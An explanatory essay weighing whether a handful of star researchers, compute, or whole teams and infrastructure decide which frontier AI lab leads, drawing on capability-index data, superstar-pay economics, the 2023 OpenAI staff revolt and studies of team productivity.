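# Do a Few Researchers Decide Who Leads in AI?

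## What it would mean for a few people to decide a lead

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the main American ones, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the strongest in China. Each employs hundreds or thousands of technical staff, and some pay a few researchers tens of millions of dollars a year. Pay on that scale suggests that these companies' leaders think a handful of researchers can put one lab's models ahead of another's. Some observers instead attribute a lead to a lab's teams and infrastructure, or to the amount of computing power it can buy.

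Governments have a stake in whether computing power or a small group of researchers decides who leads in AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those shares are a good measure of national strength only if computing power decides who leads. If a few dozen people decide it, a country with a tenth of the chips could catch up by recruiting the right people, and a company with the largest data centres could fall behind after a few resignations. Export controls on chips would then do less to preserve a lead than visa rules and employment contracts.

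### What goes into a better model

Researchers at a frontier lab propose changes to how models learn, try them in small training runs, and choose which ones to include in a large, expensive run. Some of their colleagues prepare training data or build the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error. Others rewrite low-level code so that the same chips do more work. Much of this work consists of experiments, which take up chips. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most researchers said the time experiments take to run was the main limit on how much abundant research labour would speed up progress. One described a backlog of tasks already waiting for machines.

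Progress in AI depends on people, data, compute (the computing power that labs use to train models and run experiments), and shared methods. For example, every leading lab builds on the Transformer, a network design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017, so knowing about it gives no lab an edge over the others.

Algorithmic progress is the name for improvements in methods and data that give the same capability for less compute. Anson Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the whole curve to the left, because each level of capability now takes less compute to reach. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and multiplying it by the physical compute gives effective compute:

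effective compute = efficiency gain × physical compute

In principle, one can express the value of a researcher's ideas as an amount of compute. Suppose one lab trains on 100 units of compute and its rival on 200. If the smaller lab's researchers find methods twice as efficient as the rival's, the labs are level. If the methods are only 30% more efficient, the smaller lab has the equivalent of 130 units and is still well behind.

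In practice, it is unclear how much compute a research idea can replace. Ho's best guess is that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions, so part of what looks like insight may be something a lab can buy. The gain from an idea can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho cites, compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. An idea of that kind helps a lab more if the lab already has more compute, so it is hard to say how much of the resulting advantage is due to the person who had the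 idea.

### Measuring a lead

A lead is how far one lab's best model is ahead of a rival's, in benchmark points or in months. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and it stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

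On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous high, as Bogaart and colleagues note, was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. At that rate, Anthropic's five-point lead amounted to roughly four months.

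The lead did not last four months. By November 17 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026) treats them as the two models at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Converting a gap into months measures its size at the ordinary pace of progress. How long the gap lasts depends on release dates, and a rival may have its next model almost ready. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, and that the second-longest spell, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. When the top model changes this often, a researcher whose departure delays a release by a few weeks can change which lab leads the index, even if the labs' relative strength barely changes.

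Small leads are also hard to tell from noise. When Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, it scored 162.5, against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and the 90% error range on each score was about six points wide. A model's score can also change. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reported a score of 166 for Astra in September, but by November its score was 169, a change equivalent to two and a half months of progress. Converting points into months also depends on the assumed rate of improvement. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a five-point gap would count as ten months.

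Which model leads also depends on what is measured. Barry and Lee found Astra ahead of every other model in mathematics but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. On a different composite, from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is still behind Fable 5.2, although it comes first in tests of scientific workflows, 3D design and robotics. An overall gap of two or three points is too small to support claims about whose genius produced it.

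### Credit and replacement

Suppose a lab makes 100 units of improvement in a year, and everyone there credits one researcher with 30 of them. After she resigns, her colleagues continue her most promising projects and get 18 units from them. A new hire contributes 4. The chips that ran her experiments go to other people's next-best ideas, which yield 3 more. The lab now makes 95 units a year. Her share of output was 30%, but her replacement value, meaning how much less the lab achieves once others have taken over her work, is 5%.

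The figures are invented, but the difference matters for a lead. If improvements translate evenly into index points, losing 30% of a year's progress sets a lab back 4.2 points, or between three and four months, which is most of the gap that Fable 5.2 opened. Losing 5% sets it back 0.7 points, or less than three weeks, which is too little to detect on the ECI.

A person's replacement value can also exceed their credit. An engineer who keeps large training runs from failing may get credit for almost none of a lab's results and still set the lab back a great deal by leaving. The loss is usually worst in the first weeks, before anyone has learned the job. Publications, citations, prizes and pay mostly track credit. Replacement value can be judged only when somebody leaves, or when a researcher can convincingly estimate what would have happened if they had.

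### What the claim requires

Several things must all be true for a few researchers to decide who leads. One is that output is very unequal, with a small group accounting for much of what a lab achieves. If the best researchers were only somewhat better than the median researcher, no small group could matter much.

The inequality also has to reflect differences between the researchers themselves. A researcher may have an excellent record because she joined the right project early, had more chips than her peers, or happened to try the variant that worked. A rival that hires her for that record doesn't get the circumstances that helped produce it. The researchers must also be hard to replace, in the sense of the example above.

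Rivals must also be slow to copy. Ho points out that if innovations are easy to replicate, another lab catches up shortly after the first one's breakthrough. Reasoning models are an example. OpenAI released o1-preview, which scores 135.8 on the ECI, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which scores 139.7, three points below the full version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. The speed of copying limits the size of a lead, but a group that keeps having ideas can still hold one. If rivals need four months to absorb each idea, the originating lab can stay about four months ahead for as long as it keeps producing them.

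Finally, the researchers' effect has to be large relative to the gaps in compute. If a rival has twice the compute, a group of researchers must double their lab's efficiency to change who leads. If the two labs have equal compute, a 20% improvement would be enough. The claim is therefore much easier to believe about labs with similar resources than about a rich lab and a poor one, and evidence from similar labs does not carry over to unequal ones.

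A few researchers can produce far more than their peers without deciding who leads. They may owe their records to their positions, others may be able to replace them within months, or their ideas may reach every competitor by the next release. Arguments about star researchers often show that output is unequal and then assume that the stars decide the lead.

### How many would have to quit

In *notfnofn's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Terence Coelho (notfnofn) asked how many technical researchers would have to quit for frontier AI progress to run at half speed over the next year. In this scenario, someone who knows every researcher's history picks who leaves so as to do the most damage, and the labs may hire replacements immediately. Choosing the best people tests how unequal researchers are, and allowing new hires tests whether anyone can fill their places. Half speed would mean gaining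 seven ECI points in a year instead of fourteen, a difference easily large enough to see.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to step away from capability work for some months if enough of their peers across all frontier labs do the same. The number of signatures needed depends on Coelho's answer. But his question is about the whole field, and a lead is measured against rivals. If every lab lost its ten best people on the same day, progress might slow without changing the ranking. The relevant case for a lead is one lab losing people while its rivals carry on. A lab that worked at half speed for a year would lose about six months against them.

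The most detailed reply considered a different case, in which a random set of researchers leaves after handing over its work, and the labs do not rush to replace them. By its estimate, the workforce would have to shrink about fifteenfold to halve the pace, which would take Anthropic from roughly 1,000 researchers to 66. The number is that large because compute keeps growing no matter who leaves, and because a big team gets less done per person than a small one, so cutting a team in half loses less than half its work. With uncertainty in the inputs, the middle of the range ran from 85% to 99% of researchers leaving. On slightly different assumptions, no number of resignations would halve the pace, because growth in compute alone would sustain half of it. The person who made the estimate considered that a flaw in the model, since somebody has to get the new compute working.

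Coelho answered that this showed how much a random researcher matters, but he wanted to know about the best ones. One person who replied attributed the vast majority of any lab's success to a number of people "probably in the low dozens". The same person guessed that each lab has about 100 people who are very difficult to replace, such as an engineer who wrote an entire subsystem that everybody else relies on, but said that some critical jobs are fairly easy to refill. Another valued the top researchers at 10 to 50 times the weakest colleague in good standing, but doubted that labour is the main constraint. A third, who admitted to having no relevant knowledge, put the total at between 25 and 1,000 people.

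These are guesses, mostly from people whose names and jobs are unknown, and "few" is a loose description of the numbers they give. The number matters because a rival can hire ten people, but hiring a hundred is closer to buying a company.

They are also hard to reconcile with the fifteenfold estimate. Coelho suggested assuming that 20% of about 10,000 researchers make 80% of the contributions. Removing those 2,000 people would cut total contributions fivefold. If lost contributions count like lost staff, that is well short of fifteenfold, even before the labs hire anyone. For a hundred people per lab to be enough, contributions would have to be far more concentrated, or the best researchers would have to do something that a count of labour leaves out, such as deciding which experiments get the compute.

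## The view that a few researchers decide

People who think a few researchers decide who leads in AI usually have in mind what AI researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments get compute. They think most researchers can carry out a good plan but very few can reliably tell a good plan from a bad one, so the lab that employs those few gets more out of every chip it owns.

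Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made this case while recruiting. In a July 2025 interview described in TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*, he said that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the top 50 to 70 researchers. That September he compared Meta's new lab of about 50 people to a boat in which everyone has to contribute, and said that one person who doesn't pull their weight does far more harm there than elsewhere in the company (Fortune, 2025). By June 2026 he was giving a smaller number, saying on the podcast No Priors that a dozen or a couple of dozen elite researchers would be enough (Çıtak, 2026, *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*).

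In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies competing for AI talent were betting that they need only a few more algorithmic ideas to reach superintelligence, and that a "medium-sized handful of people" can find them (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*).

### Taste when experiments are scarce

Most ideas for improving a model fail. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) notes that many ideas look promising until somebody tests them, and that the failures use a lot of labour and compute. AI has since made it easy to propose ideas, but training is still slow, so a large share of compute goes to experiments that researchers later discard, according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026).

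An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, suggests how rarely an idea for improving a model works. In March 2026 he let an AI agent spend two days looking for ways to train a small language model faster. OODA Loop reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 attempts. A researcher can test that many ideas on a small model, but no lab can run 700 experiments at the size of a frontier model, so someone has to guess which ones are worth running.

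A simple formula shows what a good guesser is worth:

useful results = number of experiments × share that succeed

Suppose a lab can run 50 large experiments a year and 10% of those its researchers choose succeed, giving it five useful results. If a new research lead raises the success rate to 15%, the lab gets 7.5. Without her, it would need 75 experiments to get as many, so her taste is worth as much to the lab as 50% more compute. She is worth more in dollars to a lab with more compute, which is why Zuckerberg mentioned his data centres when he defended the cost of hiring researchers.

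*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) turned this idea into a measurement. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for eight AI research tasks. Each expert could use up to 40 hours of one H100 chip. The experts described their experiments to an AI coding agent, which ran them, so that programming skill would not affect the result. By their measure, a researcher who matches the best expert's score with half the compute has twice the taste. Because Jaffe and Sherburn wanted a standard for AI models, they kept only the best expert attempt on each task, so their headline figures don't compare the experts with one another.

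Their transcripts do show part of what taste consists of. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Experts usually changed one thing per experiment. Of their final submissions, 72% combined published methods in a new way, 20% tuned an existing recipe, and 8% altered a component. These habits look teachable, and if they make up most of taste, it should soon spread beyond a few researchers. AI models have already learned much of it. On these tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best experts with less than half the compute, although *IdeaTaste* (2026) finds that AI is still far worse than human research communities at arriving at the concrete ideas a field goes on to pursue.

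The eight tasks left out the choice of problem, however. Altman, whose remarks on "10,000x researchers" appear in Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, thought the best people have better "problem taste" because they keep asking which problems in their field are most important and why they aren't working on them. A badly chosen problem can waste a year of a team's work, compared with a single run for a badly chosen experiment. If a few people do decide who leads, they probably do so through their choice of problems, which is also the hardest kind of choice to test.

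### Changing everything at once

The usual advice to researchers is to change one thing at a time. Testing 20 changes to a model separately takes 20 runs, and testing every pair for interactions takes another 190. Some researchers skip most of these tests and put all the changes into one ambitious run, known as a "yolo run".

Jason Wei, who saw such training runs at OpenAI, described them in a note that Latent Space reproduces. The researcher relies mainly on intuition to choose the settings, decide which parts of the model matter and foresee what could go wrong. One bad setting can ruin the run. But Wei had several times seen someone produce a state-of-the-art model on the first or second attempt while the rest of the team was stuck. He called the people who can do this "10-100x AI researchers" and thought they should have as many chips as they want.

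Such large differences in results could arise because a researcher who is a little better at each decision can be several times better at the whole job. Suppose a run works only if 20 separate choices are all right. A researcher who gets each one right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of runs, while one who gets each right 97% of the time succeeds in 54%. On average, the first needs about eight attempts and the second about two. If every attempt occupies the lab's main cluster for a month, the better researcher finishes about six months sooner.

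Reka, a start-up whose chief scientist, Yi Tay, had left Google in 2023, is the best example of how intuition can save compute. Large labs test changes on a series of ever larger models and keep the changes that work best at each step. Tay writes in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* that Reka had too little compute for this, so his team changed many things at once and relied on instinct. He says they had far fewer combinations to try because of a "strong prior", meaning a sense from earlier work of which settings are likely to succeed. Reka had 20 employees, no more than five of them on pretraining (the main training run), and about $60 million in funding. According to Latent Space, its largest model entered a public leaderboard in seventh place in 2024. By comparison, OpenAI had about 600 people at the time of GPT-4, and Google's Gemini had 950 co-authors.

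Five experienced people had evidently made up for having much less money and staff. But they came seventh, not first, and Tay says the runs "fortunately turned out well". Start-ups whose risky decisions failed don't write about them, so it is hard to know how often intuition works.

The skill may also depend on where a person works. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei mentions that a colleague might do better at yolo runs than him because the colleague had built the codebase. That kind of intuition would be less useful at another company. A successful yolo run also produces a good model early, but the team may not know why it is good. Wei learned what kinds of training work well by spending a month testing, one at a time, the choices he had made by instinct while working on OpenAI's deep research tool.

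### What failed experiments are worth

Researchers also know which ideas have failed. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o1, told Sequoia Capital that years of research went into the model and that the path to it was never clear. When OpenAI released o1, rivals learned that training a model to reason at length works, but not which approaches OpenAI had tried and dropped. Labs have little reason to publish failures, so the people who ran the failed experiments remember them best.

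Suppose a researcher remembers ten failed experiments that cost $20 million each. A rival that was about to try all ten could save $200 million by hiring her, even if her taste is no better than anyone else's. The lab she leaves still has its records and her former colleagues, who remember the same failures. She may therefore be worth a great deal to her new employer even though her old one loses little when she leaves.

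This kind of knowledge loses value quickly. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI spent years on reasoning and its rivals caught up within months. Once a rival has a method that works, knowing what failed along the way matters much less. A researcher can also reveal a secret only once. To keep a lab ahead for years, she would have to keep making good choices after that knowledge was out of date.

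### Who counts the few

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an article from about January 2025, gives one of the lowest estimates of how many people matter. Its author, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, recalls an accomplished technologist saying that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The author says that the number has since grown but that very few people can extend the frontier.

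The remark is second-hand, and the technologist is unnamed. It is also about who can build a frontier model, not who leads. If only 100 people have the necessary knowledge, a company that employs none of them can't build one, but if five companies employ 20 each, the number 100 doesn't help predict which of them will be ahead. According to the same article, there may be no employee who could stop a release alone, others replace those who resign, and executives control the training budgets.

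Zuckerberg and Altman both had commercial reasons for what they said. Zuckerberg was building a team of about 50 when he spoke of 50 to 70 people. Altman was losing staff to him, and in the interview where he spoke of a "medium-sized handful", he also said that the pool of talent is much bigger than people think. Ma quotes him as saying that OpenAI could probably find many thousands of suitable people, and that tens or hundreds of thousands worldwide are capable of the work. He added that some companies had decided to go after "a few shiny names". If Altman is right about the size of the pool, a lab that loses a star researcher can find another, but it first has to identify the people who are capable.

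### What pay can prove

The most common argument that star researchers matter is how much they are paid. Companies that see researchers' work from the inside offer some of them enormous sums, and they seem unlikely to do that for people who are easy to replace.

Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), estimates that annual pay runs from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for the best-paid people at frontier labs. Most of their colleagues get around $1 million. The figures for stars come from news reports, and some reported offers were higher. In July 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put Meta's typical offer to the people it was poaching at $200 million over four years, a hundred times what their peers earned. Zuckerberg has said the reported figures weren't accurate by themselves.

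The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 that a small difference in ability becomes a large difference in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market and buyers cannot make up for lower quality by buying more of it. Because of this superstar effect, as he called it, a person who earns a hundred times as much as another need not be a hundred times as good.

Ho's examples are a sprinter and a singer. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. Two slower runners could not have replaced him. Taylor Swift's songs reach every listener who wants them, and someone who prefers her to Ed Sheeran isn't satisfied by hearing Sheeran twice. A plumber, by contrast, can fix only one sink at a time. Pay reflects this difference, with an actor at the 90th percentile earning 4.2 times as much as the median actor and a truck driver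 at the 90th percentile earning 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

In its simplest form, the most a company would pay for a star, above the pay of the next-best person, is:

premium = market value × (star's contribution − next-best contribution)

Suppose a lab's model earns $20 billion a year. A very good researcher would raise those earnings by 1.0% and a star would raise them by 1.2%, a difference of $40 million. Competition among the many people who can do the very good researcher's work keeps the salary for it at $400,000. Few people can do what the star does, so rival labs bid up to $40.4 million, which is 101 times that salary for 1.2 times the contribution.

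Each of Rosen's conditions is necessary here. If the model earned only $200 million, the same star would be worth $400,000 more than the next-best person and would be paid twice as much. If the model still earned $20 billion, but a second very good researcher would add another 0.2%, the lab could get the star's whole advantage by paying one more $400,000 salary, and would have no reason to pay $40 million for it.

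Ho thinks that AI research meets both conditions. A handful of models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users, so an improvement reaches all those users at once. Labs can run only a limited number of experiments, so extra researchers can't just try more things. In his example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all learn from the same two experiments.

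The example depends on that overlap. If each very good researcher instead had a 20% chance of learning something from any experiment, whatever the others learned, two of them together would get insights from an average of 3.6 experiments out of ten, more than the star does. Real colleagues are somewhere in between, since they have read the same papers but don't think identically.

The gap in ability may still be large. Rosen's argument shows only that a hundredfold gap in pay is as consistent with a 20% difference in ability as with a hundredfold one. Ho points out that if research needs several skills that multiply one another, output will be very unequal. Someone who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of five such skills would be 7.6 times as productive.

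A 20% difference can still decide a close race, but the researcher is then one of many small causes that could do so, along with a slightly earlier delivery of chips or a training run that happens not to crash.

### Other reasons to pay

Competition among the labs may raise pay further. Ho notes that a company that automated much of human labour could earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the prize were $10 trillion, a researcher who raised a company's chance of winning it by one in 100,000 would be worth $100 million. He compares this to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to be slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. Companies could bid this way even for researchers who aren't exceptional, as long as each fears that its rivals will hire them instead.

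Some of the pay is for knowledge and some for management. Ho lists trade secrets, such as the failed experiments described above, as a separate reason for the gap, and he notes that Brown recently described himself as a manager. A manager who makes 50 people 10% more productive adds as much as five researchers, even without better ideas. Losing her might hurt a lab badly, but a rival that hired her would gain little unless it had a team for her to manage.

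Employers may also misjudge people. Wei calls AI research a "max-performance domain", in which someone can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. He thinks this makes interviews nearly useless. When major successes are this rare, luck is also hard to tell from skill. If 1,000 equally able researchers each have a 2% chance of a major success in any year, about four of them will have had at least two after five years, and those four will seem more able than the rest.

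In *Superstars and mediocrities*, Terviö (2009) explains how a market can overpay known names even when talent is plentiful. An employer can find out how good a novice is only by giving them real work. This is expensive if the novice turns out to be mediocre, and if they turn out to be brilliant, competitors see it too and bid up their pay. Employers therefore have little reason to try out novices, so too few get a chance and proven people become artificially scarce. The problem is worst where talent is hard to judge at first and the other costs of production are high. Terviö was writing about entertainers, managers and entrepreneurs, but the description fits frontier AI well, because nobody can show that they are good at running large experiments until a lab gives them the chips. This would reconcile Altman's two remarks, since hundreds of thousands of people might be able to do the work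 while companies fight over the few who have done it.

Lab leaders see results that outsiders don't, and they are spending their own companies' money, so their offers are some evidence that star researchers matter. But seventy researchers at $200 million each would cost $14 billion over four years, only 7% of a $200 billion investment in compute. A company could rationally pay that on a hunch that a better team would use the chips 10% more efficiently.

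### If compute is the limit

High pay for researchers seems to conflict with the view that AI development depends mainly on compute. Oliver Sourbut, who holds that view, has tried to explain the pay. It seems to imply either that labs gain a lot from each additional good researcher or that a few researchers are vastly better than the rest. He grants that the second explanation looks more plausible at first, because labs have kept their research staffs fairly small.

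He prefers a different one. In his view, taste varies fairly smoothly from person to person, and extra researchers working in parallel add less and less, or even do harm if their taste is worse. But the reward for being slightly ahead rises steeply, because the lab with the best model can charge a high margin until a competitor matches it. Suppose a small edge in research speed keeps a lab in first place for eight months of the year instead of six, and each month in first place is worth $500 million. The edge brings in an extra $1 billion a year, although the lab's models are barely better than its rival's.

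Rosen's effect comes from how many customers one person's work can reach, while Sourbut's comes from the order in which labs finish and would hold even in a modest market if customers flocked to whichever lab was first. Sourbut cites the sharp fall in the price of using AI models as a sign that margins vanish quickly, though he concedes that more efficient models would also lower prices. He adds that a few new competitors with enough capital enter each year, which would be surprising if competing depended on a handful of irreplaceable people.

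If a few researchers were vastly better than everyone else, a lab that gathered enough of them should pull away from its competitors. If Sourbut is right, labs should instead stay close together and swap places often. What happened in November 2026, when OpenAI drew level with Anthropic within days, fits Sourbut's view better. But labs could also stay level because each has its own exceptional researchers, or because they copy one another quickly, so this evidence favours his view but doesn't settle the question. He also suspects that a team's research culture matters more than any one member's taste.

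### The threat to leave OpenAI

People sometimes cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as proof that AI companies depend on their talent. The board dismissed Altman on a Friday. Around 500 employees then threatened in a letter to quit unless the directors resigned and brought him back, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Several of them posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Altman returned, and Brookings cites the episode as an example of AI researchers' power.

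It was a clear case of collective bargaining power. Losing 97% of the staff at once would wreck almost any company, including one where each employee is easy to replace. A transport strike can stop a city's buses even though the operator could replace any one driver within weeks.

Replacement value assumes that everyone else stays and takes over the work, so adding up individual values doesn't give the loss from a mass departure. If each of the 770 employees had a replacement value of 0.05%, the total would be less than 40%. Yet if all 770 left, the lab would lose everything, because nobody would be there to take over. The directors' defeat could have come from fear of losing 20 particular researchers or from fear of losing everyone.

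The threat also depended on the staff having somewhere to go. Their letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know*, said Microsoft had assured them that there were positions for all OpenAI employees at a new subsidiary. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, so the staff could have expected to keep working together on similar machines. If Microsoft had thought that only a few dozen people mattered, it could have made offers to just those few. It offered to take everyone, perhaps because that made the threat more convincing, or because it thought the researchers would be worth less without their usual colleagues.

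## The view that teams and infrastructure decide

Microsoft's offer to hire every OpenAI employee makes sense if a lab's strength lies in how hundreds of people work together. On this view, good ideas for improving a model are common, and many are public. Rivals find it much harder to match an organisation whose data, software and tests all work well at the same time than to copy those ideas. A star researcher may supply an important idea, but it helps only if everyone else's work is good enough to get it into a finished model.

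### What has to go right

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek built a family of models. Its staff assembled a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). They rewrote low-level code so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. After the main training run, they trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned first from chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. A single model then learned to imitate all the specialists. The practice tasks required sandboxes, where a model can run code without harming anything else, and a service that could carry on after a machine failed. Staff also tested the result on benchmarks and on jobs such as Chinese writing and office work.

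One change to V4's design shows how these jobs depend on one another. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its result to a copy of what it received. Other researchers had proposed "hyper-connections", which keep several copies and let the network learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. Mixing can amplify a signal slightly in each layer, and 5% amplification per layer would make the signal almost 19 times as strong after 60 layers. DeepSeek prevented this by allowing no negative mixing weights and making each row and column of the matrix of mixing weights add up to one. Its engineers then wrote special code to limit the memory and computing time needed.

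So a published idea needed a mathematical fix and new low-level code before it was useful in a large model. One gifted person may have thought of the fix, but she would still have needed colleagues to make it efficient enough to use. Good engineering also wasn't enough to put DeepSeek in the lead. The company estimated that its best V4 model was about three to six months behind the leading models at reasoning.

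### The O-ring model

Economists have a standard model of work that one mistake can ruin, which Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after a part of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because the O-rings malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day. In the model, expected output is:

output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

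Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%, or might always take 5% off its value.

Because the q's multiply, one low value drags down the whole product. Suppose that building a model has five stages (data, training software, experiments, reinforcement learning and evaluation) and that a perfect model would be worth $10 billion. A lab that scores 0.9 at every stage gets 59% of that value. A second lab scores 0.99 at four stages, but badly designed rewards leave its reinforcement learning at 0.5. It gets only 48%, even though it is better than the first lab at the other four stages. Hiring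 a brilliant researcher who raised its experiments from 0.99 to 1 would gain the second lab about $50 million, while raising its reinforcement learning to 0.9 would gain it $3.8 billion.

By the same arithmetic, strong labs can outbid weak ones for good people. Raising one stage from 0.9 to 0.99 is worth $865 million if the other four stages are at 0.99, but only $216 million if they are at 0.7. Kremer concludes that firms end up with workers of similar skill, because those that already have good workers gain the most from hiring another. A researcher's large contribution at a top lab is therefore partly due to her colleagues.

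Kremer's model supports only part of the organisational view. He assumes that a firm cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones, so in his model an excellent organisation is just one with an excellent person in every job. The model is a better argument against the idea that only a few people matter, because if every stage can spoil the product, a lab depends on far more people than the handful who choose its experiments.

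Labs can also repair many of their mistakes. When reinforcement learning fails, the lab still has the model from the main training run and can try again. A procedure that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, although this helps only if somebody can tell a success from a failure. Training specialist models separately also helps, because a mistake in the coding model need not affect the mathematics model. Repairing a mistake takes time and compute, but an unnoticed one, such as test questions leaking into the training data, can mislead the lab about every later decision.

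### Strong and weak members of a team

Scientists work in teams much more than they used to. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. Expensive equipment can't explain the rise in mathematics, but growing specialisation might.

Teams have also overtaken lone authors in producing the most influential work. In the 1950s, the most cited papers in science and engineering were more likely to come from a lone author than from a team. By about 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a lone author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. Teams have some advantage in citations because several authors can cite and promote their own paper, but excluding self-citations reduces teams' average citation advantage by only 5 to 10%.

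A team can still owe its success to one member. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones tested this in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), using 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. They gave each person a score, a, based on the citations to all their work, alone and with others. They then modelled a team's impact as:

team impact = β × [(a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) ÷ n]^(1/ρ)

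The number β is the general advantage of a team of that size, and ρ determines how much weight each member's score gets. If ρ is 1, the formula takes the ordinary average of the members' scores. A very high ρ makes the best member decisive, and a very negative one the worst. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that ρ was typically near −1, the value that gives the harmonic average, which puts more weight on the weaker members.

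If two researchers score 10 and 2, their ordinary average is 6, but their harmonic average is 3.3. Doubling the stronger one's score to 20 raises the team's impact by 9%, while doubling the weaker one's score to 4 raises it by 71%. If frontier labs worked this way, a company would do better to improve its weaker researchers than to pay for a star.

The pattern could also arise if famous scientists give their best ideas to projects with equally famous colleagues and help students with more modest projects. The students' papers would then have less impact even if the students did nothing to hold the work back. The teams are also tiny compared with a frontier lab, where a weak researcher need not work on the most important project.

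Medical Design Briefs describes an analysis of 65 million papers, patents and software projects in which work became less disruptive with each additional team member. Work counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing what came before it. Big teams more often develop recent, popular ideas, which suits a lab turning a known method into a better product but leaves room for a small group to find the next method. A lab may need a small group to get ahead and a big team to turn the group's idea into a model before rivals do.

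### The names on a model report

Contributor lists give a rough idea of how many people it takes to build a modern model. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists at least 88 contributors to Google's model before the letter I. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 core contributors to Alibaba's model and more than 60 others. DeepSeek-V4's author list, as cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), has at least 81 names before the letter K. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had more than 100 authors, according to the citation in *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026).

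Much of this staff works on infrastructure. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model for robots and other physical machines, lists 34 people under training infrastructure and at least 35 under the software that serves the model to users, with some people under both.

Smaller groups can build large models too. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim et al., 2026) credits 43 people for a South Korean model, of whom 20 worked on data, 18 on the model and only two on computing infrastructure. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) lists 52 contributors, most of them at the Korean company Upstage. Neither model leads the field, but the Korean groups probably had less compute as well as fewer people, so this can't show that a frontier model needs a bigger team.

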